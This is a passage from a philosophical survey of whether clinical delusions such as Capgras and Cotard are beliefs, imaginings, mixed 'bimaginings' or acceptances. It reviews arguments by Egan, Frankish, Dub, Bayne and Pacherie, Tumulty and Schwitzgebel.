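Egan makes a parallel proposal about self-deception, suggesting that self-deceived people have a "besire", a state between belief and desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites his chapter for the idea that delusions share features with desires. This citation is easily misread, because Egan brings in desire to explain self-deception, while he describes delusion as a mixture of belief and imagination.

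Geraldine, the mother who denies that her son smokes marijuana, illustrates how a besire might work. She wants it to be true that he doesn't smoke. His bloodshot eyes are evidence that he does, but they give her no reason to stop wanting it to be false. If her state responds to evidence partly as a desire does, it can persist despite this evidence. If it also has some of the effects of a belief, she will sincerely defend her son when her husband worries. Her fear when he comes home late is harder to explain with a besire, and might have to come from a separate suspicion.

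Choosing desire makes sense for self-deception, because self-deceived people usually want the claim to be true. It would fit Capgras and Cotard delusions poorly, since few people want their spouse to have been replaced by a stranger. Noordhof notes that a motive is harder to find in these delusions than in some others, such as a stroke patient's denial that her left side is paralysed.

### What a bimagining should do

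Noordhof's main complaint is that Egan leaves the role of bimagination unclear. The attitude fits the patients it was designed to describe, but this doesn't settle when a bimagining interacts with a person's beliefs or how it affects her emotions.

The gap is easiest to see with a simple inference. Suppose Fred believes that he should ask any stranger in his house to leave. If he also believed that the woman in the kitchen was a stranger, he would conclude that he should ask her to leave. If he only imagined that she was a stranger, he would draw no such conclusion outside the imagined story. But if he bimagines it, Egan could give at least three answers:

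- Fred comes to believe that he should ask her to leave. But then his delusion would spread one conclusion at a time, and it would soon stop being circumscribed.
- Fred bimagines that he should ask her to leave. This keeps the conclusion away from his beliefs, but one then needs to know when a bimagining leads to action, since Fred did once go out to look for Wilma.
- Fred concludes nothing. But he did conclude something from the delusion, namely that Wilma had probably gone out.

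If each of the five rows in Fred's table could go only two ways, like belief or like imagining, there would be 2⁵ = 32 possible roles. One of them is belief and another is imagining, which leaves 30 mixtures. Saying that Fred bimagines means only that he has one of these 30, which by itself tells us little about what he will do next.

Emotion is a further difficulty, because belief and imagining can both be upsetting. A man would be frightened if he believed that someone had replaced his wife, and he might well be frightened if he vividly imagined it. It isn't obvious why a mixture of the two should leave him calm. Feelings about imagined events do depend more on a person's purposes than feelings about believed events. Sinhababu reports Nichols's example of the film *Dr. Strangelove*, whose viewers laugh at a nuclear catastrophe that would horrify them if they believed it was happening. But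 this doesn't help much with Fred, because he wasn't seeking entertainment.

Egan could reply that the second ingredient should sometimes be supposing. As Noordhof explains, people can suppose that a friend has had an accident without feeling much about it, just to work out what would follow, whereas imagining the accident tends to involve their emotions. A mixture of belief and supposing would better describe a calm patient's attitude, and a distressed patient might still be bimagining. But delusions would then no longer all involve the same new attitude.

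A more general reply is that Egan set out to show that mixed states are possible and worth looking for, and could leave psychologists to find out which mixtures exist. This seems fair as a defence of the possibility. But it weakens the claim that bimagination explains any particular patient's behaviour, because for now we can only learn what the patient's bimagining does by observing that behaviour.

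Noordhof thinks that belief with an excusing condition does better here, since we can imagine being in the condition and see how we might behave. In an example he takes from the philosopher Amy Kind, a woman has just died, and her partner hears a noise in the next room and thinks for a moment that it is her. The partner does believe that she is dead, but the belief hasn't sunk in yet. A new and shocking belief can therefore be poorly connected with the rest of someone's thinking. This may describe the first weeks of some delusions quite well. It would be less convincing for a delusion that had stayed cut off for years, and someone who holds that delusions are beliefs would need a different excusing condition for that case.

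### Sinhababu's explanation without a new attitude

Sinhababu agrees with Egan that patients with delusions aren't simply believing or imagining. But he thinks perception and emotion can explain Capgras delusion without an intermediate state. Recognising a face involves both identifying whose it is and feeling that it is familiar. People with prosopagnosia can't identify faces, but their skin conductance, a bodily sign of emotional arousal, still rises when they see a familiar one. In a 1990 study, patients picked out which of two faces they had seen before only 53% of the time, barely better than chance, but they preferred the face they had seen before 70% of the time, presumably because it felt familiar.

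In Capgras delusion the pattern is reversed. Patients can say who a face looks like, but they lack the feeling of familiarity and the rise in skin conductance. Sinhababu suggests that a patient who looks at his wife and feels no familiarity comes to believe that she is an impostor, without any theory of how it happened. Sinhababu compares this to waking up and finding that his whole body looked blue. He would probably come to believe that he was blue, try to wash it off, and leave most of his other beliefs alone. If he couldn't see himself for a while, he might begin to doubt it, then become sure again when he next looked.

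This is a good explanation of where the delusion comes from and why it concerns faces. It does less to explain why the delusion has so little effect on what the patient does. A man who believed he had turned blue would probably see a doctor. If a stranger had replaced his wife, the consequences would be even more obvious, and he wouldn't need a theory of how it happened to start worrying about where she was. Egan can also accept everything Sinhababu says about faces and familiarity. The missing feeling might cause a bimagining as easily as a belief, and the experiments don't show which it causes.

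### Why patients say that they believe it

Some patients say that they believe the delusional claim, as well as asserting it. Miyazono (2019), in *How to Distinguish Belief from Imagination*, uses this against a simple theory of self-knowledge, on which people learn what they believe by watching their own behaviour. If Egan is right, a man with Capgras delusion behaves in a way that is intermediate between believing and imagining. On the simple theory, he should then conclude that he is in an intermediate state, but he concludes that he has a belief.

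Miyazono uses the case to challenge the theory of self-knowledge, not to refute Egan, but it still leaves Egan with something to explain. Miyazono argues that listening to his own inner speech wouldn't help the patient, because the same sentence, "my wife has been replaced by an impostor", could go through his mind whether he believed it or imagined it. Miyazono also mentions that believing may have a distinctive feel. If it does, Egan could say that a bimagining feels like a belief although it has only some of a belief's effects.

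Noordhof doubts that the feeling and the effects can be separated so easily. Someone who felt convinced that the bridge she was crossing was about to collapse should at least be anxious and walk faster. If feeling convinced partly consists in being ready to react like this, the original puzzle returns, because Fred would feel convinced without much of that readiness.

Egan's best reply, I think, is that patients have no word for bimagination. When a doctor asks Fred whether he believes or is imagining that his wife is a double, he has only those two words to choose from. He hasn't made the idea up for fun, he can't just drop it, and he is prepared to contradict his wife about it, so "believe" is the closer word. Choosing it would make him slightly wrong about his own mind, but harmlessly, like someone who calls a turquoise dress blue.

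Levy objected to Currie that taking yourself to believe something seems to be enough for believing it. The same objection would apply to Egan if Fred really takes himself to believe that Wilma is missing. Egan therefore has to treat Fred's "I believe it" as a loose choice of words by someone who hasn't thought much about his own attitudes. This is plausible for a patient answering a quick question, but less so for one who has discussed the matter with a psychiatrist for months and still insists that he believes it.

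### Gipps on reality and imagination

The philosopher and clinical psychologist Richard Gipps raises a more basic objection in a blog post, *bimagining, pimagining* (2016). "Pimagining" means a mixture of perceiving and imagining, which would be the corresponding account of hallucination. Gipps thinks such proposals improve on the idea that patients imagine something and misidentify what they are doing, because they place the confusion in the patient's state itself, where he thinks it belongs.

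Gipps objects that belief and imagination are not separate things that could be combined. Imagining is defined by its contrast with being in touch with reality, through perception or belief, and a creature is capable of one only if it is capable of the other. Before a person has that contrast, Gipps says, "it's all a bit of a mush". Similarly, he argues that in perceiving something, a person also becomes aware of herself as distinct from it. He thinks that describing a person as happening to be in one state or another leaves this out, and so can't show how severe disturbances of the self are related to delusions and hallucinations.

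Egan could reply that two things can be understood only by contrast with each other and still have something between them. Nobody could understand "day" without "night", but dusk falls between them. He could also say that he and Gipps are answering different questions, since a state's functional role is what the state does, regardless of what went wrong to produce it. If a person became less able to tell what is real from what she imagines, some of her thoughts might well end up with mixed roles.

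This reply works best for a delusion on a single theme. If a patient misidentifies only his wife, and can otherwise tell a film from the news, he can still make the distinction that Gipps describes, and one can compare his delusion with his other beliefs. In schizophrenia the disturbance may be much broader. If a patient's whole sense of what is real has changed, her other beliefs may not play their normal role either, and it is hard to say which parts of her delusion come from belief and which from imagination.

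## Frankish's account of delusions as acceptances, 2009 to 2017

Frankish set out his account of delusions as acceptances in a 2009 chapter, "Delusions: A Two-Level Framework", and returned to it several times over the next five years. He could draw on existing work about acceptance, whereas Egan could say little about what a bimagining does because nobody had described the attitude before. The philosopher Richard Dub later revised Frankish's account, most fully in a 2017 paper.

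### Accepting a claim without believing it

L. Jonathan Cohen and Michael Bratman both published accounts of acceptance in 1992. For Cohen, to accept a claim is to adopt a policy of using it as a premise. Bratman stresses that people accept things in a particular context and for a particular purpose. For example, someone planning building work might accept, when budgeting, that it will cost the highest of three estimates, although she would bet on a lower figure.

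The standard example of acceptance is a defence lawyer. While she prepares her case, she treats her client's innocence as settled. She concludes that the witness who identified him must have made a mistake, looks for reasons why, and asks the jury to acquit. At home she may think that he probably did it, and she wouldn't trust him with her money. She accepts that he is innocent only at work, out of professional duty.

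A lawyer who accepts that her client is innocent is doing more than imagining it. Noordhof points out that people act on what they accept and treat it as true in the actual world, whereas they treat what they imagine as true only in an imaginary one. This makes acceptance a promising candidate for the attitude involved in delusion, because a man with Capgras delusion is talking about his actual wife.

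### Frankish's two levels

Frankish (2011), in *Delusions, Levels of Belief, and Non-doxastic Acceptances*, starts from two ways people use the word "believe". They say a cat believes it is about to get its dinner, judging only by what the cat does. They also use the word for something that only a reflective person can have, a view that she is aware of, has made up her mind about and can call on when she needs it. He thinks the word refers to a different kind of state in each case.

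A level 1 belief in a claim is a disposition to act in ways that would be rational if the claim were true, given the person's other beliefs and desires. A man who reaches for the right cupboard while chatting to a guest relies on level 1 beliefs about his kitchen. A level 2 belief is a commitment to use the claim as a premise in conscious reasoning, so it is a kind of acceptance.

| | Level 1 belief | Level 2 belief |
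|---|---|---|
| What it is | A disposition to behave as if the claim were true | A policy of reasoning from the claim |
| Awareness | The person is not conscious of it | The person is conscious of it |
| How she gets it | Without trying | By making up her mind |
| Degrees | Any strength, from none to complete confidence | She has it or she doesn't |
| Relation to other attitudes | Observers can ascribe it only along with her other beliefs and desires | She can recall it and use it on its own |

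Level 2 depends on level 1, because a policy has no effect unless somebody wants to carry it out. In the lawyer's case, it would work roughly like this:

1. At level 1, she wants to serve her client and is confident that reasoning from his innocence will help.
2. She therefore adopts a policy of using his innocence as a premise in her work.
3. When she reads the witness statement, she consciously reasons that her client is innocent, that the witness must be mistaken, and that she should challenge the identification.
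4. She challenges it, because at level 1 she wants to carry out the policies she has adopted.

The two levels can conflict. Someone like Juliet may accept at level 2 that the races are equal but keep biased dispositions at level 1. The levels can also converge, since a person who keeps reasoning from a claim may gradually develop the habits of someone who believes it at level 1.

Frankish distinguishes the lawyer's acceptance from belief by her motive. A person who accepts a claim because it seems true to her has a level 2 belief, and she will normally rely on it in every part of her life. If she accepts it because treating it as true would be useful, loyal or comforting, whether or not it is true, she has a non-doxastic acceptance.

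On Frankish's account, motive determines whether an acceptance is a belief, so two patients could say the same things, reject the same evidence and fail to act in the same situations, although only one of them believed what she said. Asking them might not reveal the difference, because Frankish assumes that the motives are usually unconscious. Noordhof instead uses scope, and treats a non-doxastic acceptance as a policy that someone follows in only part of her practical reasoning. A circumscribed delusion can hardly be a belief by Noordhof's criterion, but it might still be one by Frankish's.

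### Why a patient might say it and stay at home

Frankish gives two reasons why an acceptance may have little effect on what people do. The first is that it doesn't guide routine behaviour automatically. A person has to notice what she is doing and bring it into line with what she has accepted, much as she would with a moral principle. A man who accepts that his wife is an impostor may still sit down next to her on the sofa, because he sits there every evening out of habit.

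The other reason is that stronger desires may outweigh the patient's wish to follow his policy. According to Noordhof, Frankish's 2009 chapter mentions the desires to go on living at home, to avoid falling out with the wider family and to escape the upheaval that would follow.

Suppose, for illustration, that Martin accepts that an impostor has replaced his wife, and that following this policy is worth 10 units to him on any occasion. He does what the policy requires if the drawbacks amount to less than 10 units.

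| What the policy requires | Value of following it | Cost to Martin | Difference | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling his doctor "she is an impostor" | 10 | 2 | +8 | Says it |
| Reporting his wife missing | 10 | 9 | +1 | Reports it, but only just |
| Leaving home | 10 | 40 | −30 | Stays |

Martin's acceptance is equally strong in all three rows, and only the burden of acting differs. In the middle row, the decision is close. On a day when he was tired and the burden of going to the police was 11, he wouldn't go. This could produce patchy behaviour like Fred's.

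The table leaves something out, though. An ordinary believer has a home to lose too, but he would also think about what had happened to his wife. Suppose that if an impostor really had taken her place, leaving to look for her would be worth 100 units to Martin. Let *p* be his level 1 confidence that this has happened. He leaves if

100*p* + 10 > 40,

which means that he leaves if *p* is above 0.3. If his confidence is 0.9, the left side comes to 100 and he goes. If it is 0.01, the left side comes to 11 and he stays. His attachment to his home therefore explains why he stays only if he is also fairly unconvinced at level 1. Frankish can accept this, because he allows the levels to conflict. But then he also has to explain why Martin's level 1 confidence stays low while he insists that his wife is an impostor.

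Nobody can measure these strengths directly, so one could choose numbers to fit almost any patient. The account still leads to some predictions. If a neighbour offered Martin a room and his reluctance to leave had a strength of only 5, he should leave. A patient who says that the nurses are poisoning her, but eats out of habit, should at least hesitate if someone reminds her of that claim while she is eating. If she agrees that the food is poisoned and calmly keeps eating, habit can't be the explanation. It is also hard to see what she could want from lunch that would outweigh a policy she defends so firmly.

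Frankish assumes that a disturbance of perception or emotion has already caused the patient serious distress, and that this distress has no delusional content of its own. Her unreflective behaviour shows the distress directly. A woman with Cotard delusion may therefore seem withdrawn and stop looking after herself, without doing anything to suggest she thinks she is dead. This is plausible for distressed patients, but it doesn't explain why Fred seemed pleased to see the double.

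### Level 2 beliefs or something like faith

Frankish leaves open whether delusions are beliefs. They might be level 2 beliefs, at least at first, since psychiatrists usually identify a delusion from what the patient says. A level 2 delusion might later lead to a level 1 belief, perhaps with vaguer content. For instance, a man who accepts that the secret police are following him might become wary of strangers in general.

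If delusions are level 2 beliefs, failing to act on them matters less than many non-doxasticists think. A level 1 belief is just a set of dispositions to behave in certain ways. Frankish agrees with Schwitzgebel that a person who lacks many of these dispositions may be in between believing and not believing, and that no further fact would settle whether she believes the claim. For a level 2 belief, sincerely asserting the claim is normally enough, provided the speaker understands it. People would doubt her sincerity if she flagrantly ignored the claim in her reasoning and decisions, but they would attribute many lapses to weak motivation or poor reasoning. A man who says that his wife is an impostor but stays at home could therefore have a full level 2 belief and at most an in-between belief at level 1.

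The other possibility is that delusions are non-doxastic acceptances, which patients adopt because they meet an emotional or other psychological need. In his 2014 piece, Frankish suggests that patients might find comfort in a simple way of understanding what is happening to them, even a bizarre one. On this view, a patient wouldn't be irrational merely for ignoring evidence, since she never accepted the claim because of evidence. Her practical reasons for accepting it might still be bad, though.

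Frankish compares delusion with religious faith. Some religious people think it is a virtue to keep their faith despite contrary evidence, which suggests that they hold it partly out of duty. He wonders whether delusion is a pathological sort of faith. He isn't calling faith a delusion, since faith is culturally approved and usually does no harm. The comparison helps explain why a patient might hold on to a claim whatever the evidence. But religious people often have a community that shares and rewards their faith, while patients tend to defend their delusions alone and to their own detriment, so something rather different must sustain a delusion.

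Frankish adds that some delusions may be level 2 beliefs and others non-doxastic acceptances. Many acceptances may also have mixed motives, making it indeterminate whether they are beliefs. He thinks little depends on whether a delusion is called a belief. The thesis *Delusions as Hetero-Dynamic Property Clusters* similarly treats that dispute as largely verbal. But a patient's motive for accepting a delusion could matter a good deal in practice. If she accepts that the nurses are poisoning her because her food tastes odd, it may help to discuss the taste. If she accepts it because it gives her a reason for feeling terrified, her terror would probably need attention first.

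### Bortolotti's doubts about the levels

Frankish wrote his 2011 paper in response to *Delusions and Other Irrational Beliefs*, a book in which the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti defended the view that delusions are beliefs. She had considered his two levels of belief in the book but did not adopt them. She asked why a conscious belief should also have to be controlled, all-or-nothing and separable from other beliefs. She thought conscious beliefs come in degrees. She also assumed that level 2 beliefs would have no effect on behaviour, and found this implausible.

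Frankish replied that the features don't have to go together. He claimed only that the word "belief" refers to two kinds of state, dispositions and policies, in which they do in fact go together. He agreed that people can be more or less committed to a level 2 belief, but said that they either have the policy or don't, whereas someone can have a very slight degree of level 1 confidence. On the last point, he said that level 2 beliefs do affect behaviour, but they directly affect only what people do as a result of conscious reasoning, and sometimes not even that.

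Bortolotti (2011), in *In Defence of Modest Doxasticism About Delusions*, still thought the grouping partly arbitrary. She pointed out that people can detect some of their behavioural dispositions by introspection and may accept some things without explicitly deliberating. If acceptances can also turn into level 1 beliefs over time, she saw little reason to sort beliefs into types. She was willing to say that many delusions are more like acceptances than like behavioural dispositions. But she thought this described delusions better without explaining much more about them, and that it didn't count for or against calling them beliefs.

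Frankish had largely accepted that last point himself. Bortolotti's complaint about explanation seems too strong, because the two levels give a reason to expect that a delusion will affect patients' deliberate actions more than their habitual ones. One wouldn't expect this just from being told that delusions are beliefs with unusual effects. But Bortolotti also attributes some patients' failure to act to the flattened emotions and weakened motivation that psychiatric illness often causes. If she is right, a patient should do less of everything, including things unrelated to the delusion, whereas on Frankish's account a patient might be energetic in general and neglect only what her policy requires. One could compare the two explanations by observing patients' deliberate and habitual behaviour, and Frankish said in 2014 that he hoped the acceptance hypothesis would be evaluated in clinical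 settings.

### Why would anyone accept that she is dead?

If a delusion is a non-doxastic acceptance, the patient must have some reason for accepting the claim other than that it seems true. Such a reason is easier to find for a stroke patient's denial of paralysis than for Capgras or Cotard delusion. Noordhof reports that Frankish's answer in 2009 was to look into the patient's motivation. Noordhof considers this a promise of an explanation still to be given, and thinks it more natural to say that the patient accepts the claim because she takes it to be true.

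When readers of his 2014 piece asked whether delusions are voluntary, Frankish replied that accepting an interpretation of one's situation doesn't mean welcoming it. The distressed and disoriented patient accepts a particular account of what is wrong. She may find it awful but still feel that she has to acknowledge it.

This is believable, but it fits level 2 belief better than non-doxastic acceptance. People feel that they have to acknowledge a bad diagnosis because they think it is correct. A patient who feels the same need to acknowledge that she is dead is accepting it as true. To avoid this conclusion, Frankish could say that any explanation, even a horrible one, is a relief. That may be so, but "I am seriously ill" would also explain how she feels. It is less frightening, and her doctors would agree with it. So the relief of having an explanation doesn't account for why she settles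 on being dead.

### Acting on a claim one doesn't take to be true

Suppose that Martin rings the police to report his wife missing. If he believes that she is missing, it is obvious why he rings. Noordhof argues that if Martin has only a non-doxastic acceptance, the explanation is much more roundabout. On that explanation, Martin is confident, probably without realising it, that using "an impostor has replaced my wife" as a premise will lead him to do something desirable, and the premise then leads him to ring the police. Noordhof doubts that this makes the call any easier to understand.

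If someone asks the lawyer why she is defending a man she thinks is guilty, she can say that it is her job, but Martin can only say that his wife is missing. If he doesn't take that to be true, his real reason is hidden from him. Noordhof thinks the delusion then becomes something Martin is doing to himself, for motives that make little sense even to him.

Noordhof considers the reply that Martin might reason from the premise in so many situations that he gets the impression that he believes it, and would then ring the police for what he takes to be the ordinary reason. But he would then be mistaken about his own attitude, as on Currie's account of delusion, and Levy's objection to Currie would apply here too.

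Frankish can avoid these difficulties by saying that Martin's delusion is a level 2 belief. On that view, Martin accepts the claim because it seems true to him, and he rings the police because he thinks his wife is missing. This would make Frankish a doxasticist about Martin, which he has said he wouldn't much mind.

### Dub's cognitive feelings

Dub (2014) wants to keep the idea that delusions are acceptances and not beliefs, but he doesn't think patients need a motive for accepting them. In *Delusions as Acceptances*, he introduces his view by comparing acceptance to supposing something without realising one is doing so. At dinner, people may suppose something for the sake of argument and discuss it as if they believed it, but they normally know they are supposing. If they lost track of this, Dub thinks, their state would look a lot like a delusion, although people don't usually form delusions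 voluntarily. He thinks many political, religious and personal convictions are similar.

Dub had developed this view in his doctoral dissertation at Rutgers University. Among other evidence, he notes there that patients can occasionally distinguish their delusions from their other beliefs, and sometimes speak of their "delusional reality". This suggests that a delusion can feel different from an ordinary belief. It is also in slight tension with the dinner comparison, because these patients seem to have kept some insight into their own attitudes.

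A commenter on Frankish's 2014 piece, apparently Dub, distinguishes adopting a policy from having one. Adopting a policy is an action a person may take for a reason. But she might also wake up after a knock on the head in the night and find that she already has the policy. She would then reason and act just like someone who had chosen it. The commenter suggests that strong emotion can work similarly. Someone terrified of an approaching dog may immediately accept that it is dangerous, without doing so for any purpose.

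Dub thinks that in delusion, cognitive feelings lead people to form acceptances. These are feelings about how things are, such as the feeling that a face is familiar or that one knows the answer to a question. In *Delusion and Emotion*, Dub (2014) asks whether the feeling of unfamiliarity in Capgras delusion is an emotion. It doesn't make people cry or run away, but it may affect what they pay attention to, how they reason and what they accept. Dub suspects that delusions are emotional disorders, and that phobias involve temporary convictions much like delusions.

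The 2017 paper, "Delusions, Acceptances, and Cognitive Feelings", combines these ideas. As Noordhof explains it, a man with Capgras delusion looks at his wife and has a strong feeling that she is unfamiliar. He experiences the feeling as a kind of inner evidence, which leads him to accept, and keep accepting, that she is an impostor. Dub thinks that such feelings exist to produce a "temporary simulated belief", which lets people react quickly to an alarm without revising everything else they believe.

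Suppose a woman walking home feels that someone is following her. She crosses the road and works out where the nearest open shop is, but she doesn't change her mind about how safe the neighbourhood is. When nothing happens, the feeling fades and she stops reasoning this way. In Dub's account of delusion, the feeling is pathologically strong, so presumably it doesn't fade as it should.

Dub's account answers the question of why anyone would accept that she is dead, because it doesn't require the patient to gain anything by accepting it. It also suggests why some delusions have so little effect on a patient's other beliefs, since simulated beliefs are not supposed to change them. But Dub can't separate acceptance from belief as Frankish does. For Frankish, an acceptance is non-doxastic if the person adopted it for a practical reason, and Dub's patients don't adopt theirs for any reason. Dub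 therefore has to rely on the idea that a belief would lead the person to update her other beliefs and an acceptance would not.

### Noordhof's criticism of Dub

Noordhof doesn't think this is enough to show that acceptance and belief are different states. People may form beliefs quickly, by trusting their senses, other people and their own feelings, and only later check them and fit them together with their other beliefs. On this view, the woman walking home briefly believes that someone is following her and then gives up the belief. This would explain her quick reaction just as well as Dub's account does, while still counting the first step as belief. A delusion could then be a belief that the person formed quickly and never properly checked.

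Noordhof also finds the spread of some single-theme delusions harder to explain if a delusion is a simulated belief whose point is to avoid wider updating.

Noordhof thinks Dub's extension to phobias makes matters worse. Phobias strongly affect behaviour, and someone terrified of spiders may refuse to go down to the cellar. If acceptances can affect people this much, a patient's failure to act on a delusion can't show that it is only an acceptance, though that failure was one of the main reasons for thinking that delusions weren't beliefs.

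Noordhof also asks why the feeling of unfamiliarity should lead a man with Capgras delusion to claim that his wife is an impostor, when he could just say that she seems strangely unfamiliar. Noordhof thinks the obvious explanation is that the feeling makes him take the claim to be true. In that case he probably believes it, and something else keeps him from acting on it.

Dub also holds that a patient who comes to believe the content of her delusion is no longer deluded. This seems backwards, since most people would say that a woman who came to believe she was dead had become more deluded. Noordhof notes that the rest of Dub's account doesn't depend on this claim.

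Noordhof suggests that acceptance would work better for patients who feel a conflict between the delusion and what they see or what others tell them. Such a patient doesn't take the delusional claim to be true, because it clashes with sources he normally trusts, but the feeling is so strong that he can't put the claim out of his mind. This could describe someone who talks about his "delusional reality" while recognising that other people live in a different one. The account is less convincing for the woman who happily eats food she says is poisoned, because she shows no sign of conflict.

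## The dispute over whether deluded people half-believe, 2005 to 2012

Bayne and Pacherie's *In Defence of the Doxastic Conception of Delusions* (2005) defended doxasticism, the view that delusions are beliefs, against Currie's view that they are imaginings. It used Schwitzgebel's dispositional account to argue that deluded people often match the stereotype for believing their delusions better than they seem to. The woman who says that her food is poisoned may believe it, even if something about her illness or situation keeps the belief from showing.

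### Excuses for not acting on a delusion

Some philosophers think one can't make sense of a person's beliefs unless she is largely rational. Bayne and Pacherie, following the philosopher Christopher Cherniak, replied that people have too little time, memory and computing power to be ideally rational, so ideal rationality can't be a condition of having beliefs.

They also denied that "I am dead" is too incoherent for anyone to believe, since many people think of death as something other than ceasing to exist. *Can Dispositionalism About Belief Vindicate Doxasticism About Delusion?* (Porcher, 2015) supports this with the testimony of Esmé Weijun Wang, a writer who has had Cotard delusion. She woke her husband before dawn, crying with joy, to tell him that they and their dog were dead and that she had a second chance. She thought she was in an afterlife, and this made her kinder, even to telemarketers.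 Her delusion affected her feelings and behaviour much as a belief would.

The harder cases are patients who do little or nothing about their delusions. According to Bayne and Pacherie, a gap in the stereotype doesn't count against belief if something unusual about the person's situation readily excuses or explains it. A man with Capgras delusion might not ring the police because he fears they would have him committed to a psychiatric hospital, or because his illness has left him with little motivation. He might ignore what other people tell him because his wife feels unfamiliar every time he looks at her. Some patients feel that they don't control their own thoughts or movements. This may change their whole idea of what causes what, so explanations that sound absurd to others don't sound absurd to them. Bayne and Pacherie dealt with missing emotions differently, by denying that emotional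 responses belong to the stereotype for a belief.

### Tumulty's reply

Tumulty (2011), in *Delusions and Dispositionalism about Belief*, objected that Bayne and Pacherie had confused excuses with explanations. A woman who says nothing about a surprise party in front of the guest of honour has an excuse, because she is still disposed to talk about it and only the guest's presence stops her. A man who took a vow of silence twenty years ago may have lost the disposition to say what he thinks. His vow explains the loss, but he still lacks part of the stereotype. Bayne and Pacherie need excuses, because a patient who lacks a disposition still lacks it when its absence can be explained.

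The fear of hospital is a weak excuse. If a man loved his wife and really believed that someone had kidnapped her, he would probably risk a short stay in hospital to get her back. The fear excuses him only if he also thinks, for instance, that he couldn't look for her from a hospital ward.

The feeling of unfamiliarity may excuse a man with Capgras delusion for seeming to ignore evidence. He is an expert on what his wife is like, and the other experts are mostly relatives, whom he may have begun to suspect as well. He might therefore be weighing what they say and finding it unconvincing. But Tumulty points out that this excuse wouldn't work for a delusion about something many other people know about. She also doubts the appeal to a changed idea of causation. If a patient's idea of causation is strange enough to make her delusion seem plausible, it may not be an idea of causation at all, and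 then she isn't really judging how plausible the delusion is.

Low motivation would excuse a deluded person's failure to act on a belief if it left the person's dispositions intact. But Tumulty cites research on schizophrenia suggesting that patients sometimes lack motivation because they have trouble keeping in mind that something matters. If a man doesn't look for his wife because he can't hold on to the thought that she is in danger, he lacks some of the dispositions of a person who believes that she is missing.

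Leaving emotions out of the stereotype doesn't help much either, because the remaining dispositions count for more, and patients often lack those too. The expected emotions can also be strikingly absent. Tumulty cites a report that about 30% of people with Capgras delusion felt friendly towards the supposed impostor. One man was grateful to his absent wife for arranging such a nice substitute.

The number of patients who need an excuse for not acting on their delusions is uncertain. In one study, 96 of 100 people with persecutory delusions said that in the past month they had done something to protect themselves from the threat. In another, people who knew the patients reported that 77% had definitely or probably acted on a delusion in the past month, but only about half had done so on their main delusion. Tumulty accepts that some of the patients who did nothing may have had a good excuse,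 but thinks it implausible that all of them did.

Tumulty's criticism does limited damage to doxasticism, because Bayne and Pacherie never claimed that every delusion is a belief. Noordhof therefore calls their position "weak doxasticism." A patient who moves house to escape her persecutors acts as a believer would, so her behavior needs no excuse. Tumulty's argument mainly weakens the hope that dispositionalism could show that puzzling cases, such as the woman eating her dinner, are clear cases of belief.

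### Permission to say "believes"

Bayne and Pacherie could also say that the missing dispositions aren't important, since Schwitzgebel lets speakers overlook gaps that won't mislead their listeners. But Tumulty argues that this only permits them to use the word "believes". By the same reasoning, one should say "he imagines that his wife is an impostor" if that would mislead some audience less, so the reply doesn't defeat Currie's view.

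For calling someone a believer to tell us something substantial about her, dispositionalists would have to say that shared standards, not the speaker's convenience, determine which dispositions matter most. Tumulty thinks people do hold one another to such standards. If someone preaches veganism while eating a pastrami sandwich, her friends will point this out and expect her to explain herself or change her ways. This pressure helps bring people's behaviour into line with the beliefs they claim to have. On this version of dispositionalism, calling someone a believer also tells us what criticism she should be ready to answer. But many deluded people don't behave as the standards require, and they often don't respond when others try to correct them. By these standards, they don't fully believe their delusions.

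Calling a delusion a belief doesn't resolve the dispute if the standards for belief are loose, and many patients don't meet strict standards. Porcher largely agrees with Tumulty about this. A defender of Bayne and Pacherie could still look for standards in between, as Bortolotti later tried to do.

### Daiyu and the pearls

In "Mad Belief?", a commentary on Bortolotti's book, Schwitzgebel credits Bayne and Pacherie's paper and a 2009 talk by Tumulty with influencing how he applied his account to delusions. The commentary begins with David Lewis's thought experiment about "mad pain". Lewis imagined a man whose pain comes from moderate exercise on an empty stomach. It turns his mind to mathematics and makes him cross his legs and snap his fingers, and he has no wish to get rid of it. Lewis thought the man might really be in pain.

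Schwitzgebel asks whether there could be a "mad belief" in the same sense. He imagines Daiyu, who supposedly believes that most pearls are white. She acquired this belief by watching the sun set over the Pacific for four seconds, and she might lose it if she put daisies in her hair. She says that most pearls are black, and she wouldn't think of suggesting pearls to a friend who wanted white jewellery. Her "belief" makes the left side of her body flush when she is on the telephone, and makes her say "seventeen" when someone asks for a number between one and twenty.

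Schwitzgebel concludes that Daiyu doesn't believe that most pearls are white. On Lewis's view of pain, a state can count as pain because it plays the role of pain in most people, even if it doesn't play that role in the madman. Schwitzgebel thinks that a belief, by contrast, has to play the role of belief in the person who has it. He calls this view "token functionalism". His own version considers only a belief's effects, not its causes, so it wouldn't matter to him that a patient came to think she was dead in a very unusual way. But he says that his argument works on any version of token functionalism.

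Daiyu is a convincing example partly because she lacks every part of belief's usual role. She doesn't even think to herself that pearls are white, so philosophers who disagree about delusion can agree about her. For instance, Clutton, in *A new defence of doxasticism about delusions*, links belief to conscious experience and doesn't require believers to behave rationally. He could deny that Daiyu believes that pearls are white and still say that a patient who feels convinced she is dead believes it. The example shows that a belief must play some of its usual role, but not which parts of that role matter most.

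### From vague belief to vague delusions

Schwitzgebel then imagines a series of cases leading from himself, who believes that most pearls are white, to Daiyu, who doesn't. Suppose, for example, that the belief involves 100 dispositions and 101 people stand in a row. The first person has all 100 dispositions, the next has 99, and so on down to Daiyu, who has none. It would be odd if the person with 57 definitely believed it and the person with 56 definitely didn't. If there is no such sharp boundary anywhere in the row, some people in the middle must be unclear cases.

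A few philosophers say that even "tall" has a sharp boundary that nobody can know, and one could say the same of belief. This is hard to accept if belief is just playing a role, since nothing about the role seems to pick out 57. One could instead treat a single disposition as decisive, such as the disposition to assert the claim sincerely, and place the boundary where a person loses it. But that disposition can fade gradually too, since a person might hesitate or assert the claim only in some moods.

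The argument from the series is therefore quite strong, but it shows only that some cases are unclear. Suppose that anyone with 40 to 60 of the dispositions is an unclear case. A patient with 80 then believes her delusion, though not in a textbook way, and a patient with 20 doesn't. Similarly, "tall" is vague, but a man six foot six is clearly tall. Schwitzgebel himself grants that the vagueness of belief doesn't show that most delusions, or even any, are vague cases.

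To apply his point about vagueness to delusions, he needs to show that some patients lack a large part of the role and that their sincere assertions don't make up for it. For the first claim, he relies on cases like that of the woman who happily eats the food, but he describes them too briefly to show whether, for example, she had an excuse. Still, a few well-described patients would be enough, because he claims only that some delusions are in between.

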